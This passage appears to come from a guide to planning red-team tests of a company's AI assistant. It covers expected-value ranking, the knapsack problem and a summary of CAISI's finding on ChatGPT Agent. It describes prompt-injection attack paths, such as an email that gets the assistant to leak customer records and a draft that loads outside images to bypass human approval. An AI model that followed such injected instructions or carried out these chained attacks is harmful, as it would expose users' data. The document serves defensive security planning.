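Suppose the company is considering four tests of the assistant. For each one, it guesses the chance that the testers will find a flaw and the loss it would expect if the flaw were left unfixed. It multiplies the two and divides the result by the number of days the test needs. The figures are invented.

| Test | Chance of a finding | Loss | Days | Value | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
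| A: an email makes the assistant send out customer records | 0.4 | $500,000 | 4 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| B: improper refunds | 0.3 | $40,000 | 2 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| C: offensive replies | 0.8 | $5,000 | 1 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| D: a planted document corrupts answers | 0.2 | $100,000 | 5 | $20,000 | $4,000 |

A test's value is the loss it is expected to prevent, assuming the company repairs whatever the testers find. Because an attacker may never notice the flaw, the loss has to be weighted by the likelihood of exploitation, which *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends estimating before the engagement begins. Test A's $500,000, for example, might be a $1 million breach with an even chance of happening.

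Records and refunds need separate rows because the chance of success can differ greatly between harmful tasks, as NIST's hijacking experiments found.

The company should start with A, which is worth more than eight times as much per day as any other test. Suppose the company then requires an employee to approve any reply that contains customer records, and expects this to cut A's loss to $50,000. A's value falls to $20,000, or $5,000 a day, and B ranks first.

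#### Why the best ratio can give the wrong plan

If the testers have five days and always choose the remaining test with the highest value per day, they start with B, which leaves three days. A takes four days and no longer fits, so they choose C. D does not fit in the remaining two days, which go unused. B and C are worth $16,000 together, while A and C would have filled all five days and been worth $24,000.

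The rule fails because the testers can only run whole tests. If three days on A were worth three quarters of the full test, they could do B and then spend the remaining time on A, for a total of $27,000. In that case, taking the best ratio first would always give the best plan. In practice, testers often spend the first days learning how the system works, and a test that stops early may find nothing.

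Choosing whole tests to fit a fixed number of days is an example of the knapsack problem. The total value of the tests that fit matters more than each test's value per day. Four tests give only 16 combinations to check, counting the empty one, and 20 tests give about a million, which a computer can still check almost instantly.

An extra day can add a surprising amount of value. With six days, the testers could do A and B, worth $32,000 together. The sixth day adds $8,000 because it allows a better combination of tests, even though no test is worth more than $6,000 a day. A company that has already paid for five days should ask what a sixth would cost.

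Shorter versions of tests are also easier to fit into the available days. Suppose each day of A has the same chance of a finding if the earlier days found nothing. Two days of A would then have about a 0.23 chance of a finding, compared with 0.4 for the full test. Running the two-day version with B and C fills the five days and is worth about $27,000. The chance will be lower if the first day of A is mostly preparation, but this plan is still worth more than running the full version of A with C as long as the chance is above 0.16.

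#### Which choices survive different guesses

The figures are guesses, so the company should check how far off they can be without changing the plan. The next table shows the effect of changing one loss at a time, with the approval step and the five-day limit kept and each test run in full. Halving or doubling a chance has the same effect on the values as halving or doubling the loss.

| Change | A and C | B and C | D alone | Best plan |
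|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24,000 | $16,000 | $20,000 | A and C |
| A's loss is half as large | $14,000 | $16,000 | $20,000 | D |
| A's loss is twice as large | $44,000 | $16,000 | $20,000 | A and C |
| B's loss is twice as large | $24,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 | B and C |
| C's loss is half as large | $22,000 | $14,000 | $20,000 | A and C |
| D's loss is twice as large | $24,000 | $16,000 | $40,000 | D |

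The plan of running A and C is the best in only three of the six rows, and with the original guesses it is only slightly better than D. D becomes the best plan if its chance of a finding is above 0.24 instead of 0.2, or if A's loss is below $40,000. Few teams could justify guesses that precise, so the company could reasonably choose either plan, but it should not claim that its choice was decided by the arithmetic.

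Choosing A was much safer before the company added the approval step. A's loss would then have had to be more than 12 times smaller for D to rank above A, so rough figures were enough to make the choice.

The most important guess is now how well the approval step works. The $50,000 figure assumes that employees prevent 90% of the loss. If they prevent only half, because they approve most drafts without reading them, A's loss is $250,000 and A returns to first place at $25,000 a day. The testers could spend an hour or two putting dummy replies with another customer's details into the approval queue and counting how many the employees stop. That would improve the plan more than debating whether an offensive reply costs $5,000 or $10,000.

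The method also wrongly treats the flaws as unrelated when it adds up the tests' values, and better guesses would not fix this.

### Two flaws that seemed harmless

CAISI's July 2025 security assessment of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, shows what can go wrong when testers judge flaws one at a time. OpenAI has described the result in general terms.

CAISI's team used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released product. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, both conventional software flaws. The team at first thought the product's other protections would stop an attacker from exploiting either one.

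After further analysis, the team combined the two flaws with agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection. The combined attack got past the protections and succeeded about half the time. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites they had logged in to. OpenAI says it fixed the problems within one business day of receiving the report.

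The formula would have worked badly here. Anyone who thought the two flaws were useless to attackers would have put the loss from each at about zero, and multiplying that by any probability still gives about zero. Both flaws, and any further work on them, would have dropped to the bottom of the list.

Scoring afterwards would not necessarily have helped. FIRST tells analysts to count only a final outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve, and CAISI's team had no such outcome in mind at first. CERT/CC's definitions cover flaws that an attacker can exploit by chaining them with others, if the chain is short enough to be plausible, but an analyst can score a chain only after somebody has thought of it.

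This is one case, reported by the company whose product had the flaws. OpenAI does not say how long CAISI spent on the combination, or how many other apparently harmless flaws really were harmless, though most may have been. The case shows that an expert team's first judgement can be badly wrong, but not how often a low-ranked flaw becomes serious.

### Ranking paths

Testers can avoid part of this problem by using one row per attack path instead of one row per flaw. Each row then lists the loss from completing the path and the chance that every step works.

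For example, if drafts in the assistant's new approval step can load images from outside websites, an employee could leak a customer's details by opening a draft to check it, before deciding whether to approve it, as with Copilot Cowork.

An image in a draft seems harmless on its own, so a test for it would have zero value. An email that gets the assistant to put another customer's record in a draft also seems fairly harmless, because an employee should catch it. But together they bypass the approval step, and the loss is again $500,000.

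If such an email has a 0.4 chance of working, drafts have a 0.25 chance of loading outside images, and the two are independent, the path has a 0.1 chance of working and a value of $50,000. If testing the path takes all five days, the test is worth more than twice as much as A and C, though one of the path's steps would have ranked last on a list of single flaws.

The testers can improve on this by checking the easiest step first. Finding out whether a draft loads outside images might take an hour. If it does, the chance that the whole path works rises to 0.4 and the path's value rises to $200,000. If it does not, the path cannot work, and the testers can go back to A and C, which are worth $24,000. Ignoring the hour spent, the expected value of checking first is 0.25 × $200,000 + 0.75 × $24,000 = $68,000, compared with $50,000 for committing to the path without checking.

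Multiplying the chances of the steps gives only a rough first estimate for the whole path. The steps may not be independent, because one careless developer could have caused several of them. Errors also compound. If each of three steps has a 0.6 chance and the team guesses 0.3, its estimate for the path will be one-eighth of the true figure. A tiny estimate is therefore a weak reason for testers to dismiss a long path that ends in catastrophe.

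There are too many possible combinations of minor findings to test them all. Ten findings make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The map of the assistant narrows them down, because two findings can form a path only if the result of one gives the attacker something the other needs. Testers should keep a list of dismissed findings, with the reason for each, and review it whenever they discover a new way to influence the model. A finding dismissed as harmless because employees approve every reply, for example, could matter if that stops being true.

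### Time for unranked exploration

Ranking covers only the paths somebody has thought of, so a plan that fills every day with ranked tests leaves no time to find others. The company should reserve some time for testers to investigate whatever looks odd.

In the example, keeping one of the five days free costs the company little. The best ranked plan is then A alone, worth $20,000 instead of $24,000. The free day is worth the $4,000 difference if it offers more than a 0.8% chance of finding another flaw that would cost $500,000.

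Nobody can estimate such a chance accurately, and the same guess would also justify a second and third free day, since each costs another $4,000. The calculation shows that a small reserve is cheap, and the ChatGPT Agent case supports having one, but neither shows how large it should be. For a ten-day audit, one or two days seems sensible, and a team attacking an unfamiliar product should probably keep more.

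In a targeted audit, testers can use free time to explore within the question the client is paying to have answered, though the rules of engagement still apply. If the question is whether email can trigger a forbidden refund, they may try any unusual route from an email to a refund, but they may not look for offensive replies. A client may worry that free time is hard to supervise, so testers should record what they tried and why, including what failed, to show how they spent the time.

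It also matters who does the exploring. OpenAI credits CAISI's result to a team that combined expertise in conventional cybersecurity and AI agents, and the attack needed both. For the assistant, a tester who knows how email software loads images should spend part of the free time with one who knows how to mislead a model, since each may see how to complete a partial attack that the other discarded. The team also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the vulnerabilities, so a small company could try using an AI agent to help explore, within the same limits as its other automated testers.

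The company should schedule the unassigned testing time after the first two or three days of testing, when the testers know the system and have some strange results to follow up. If it leaves this time until the last day, a late start or a report that takes longer than planned will use it up.
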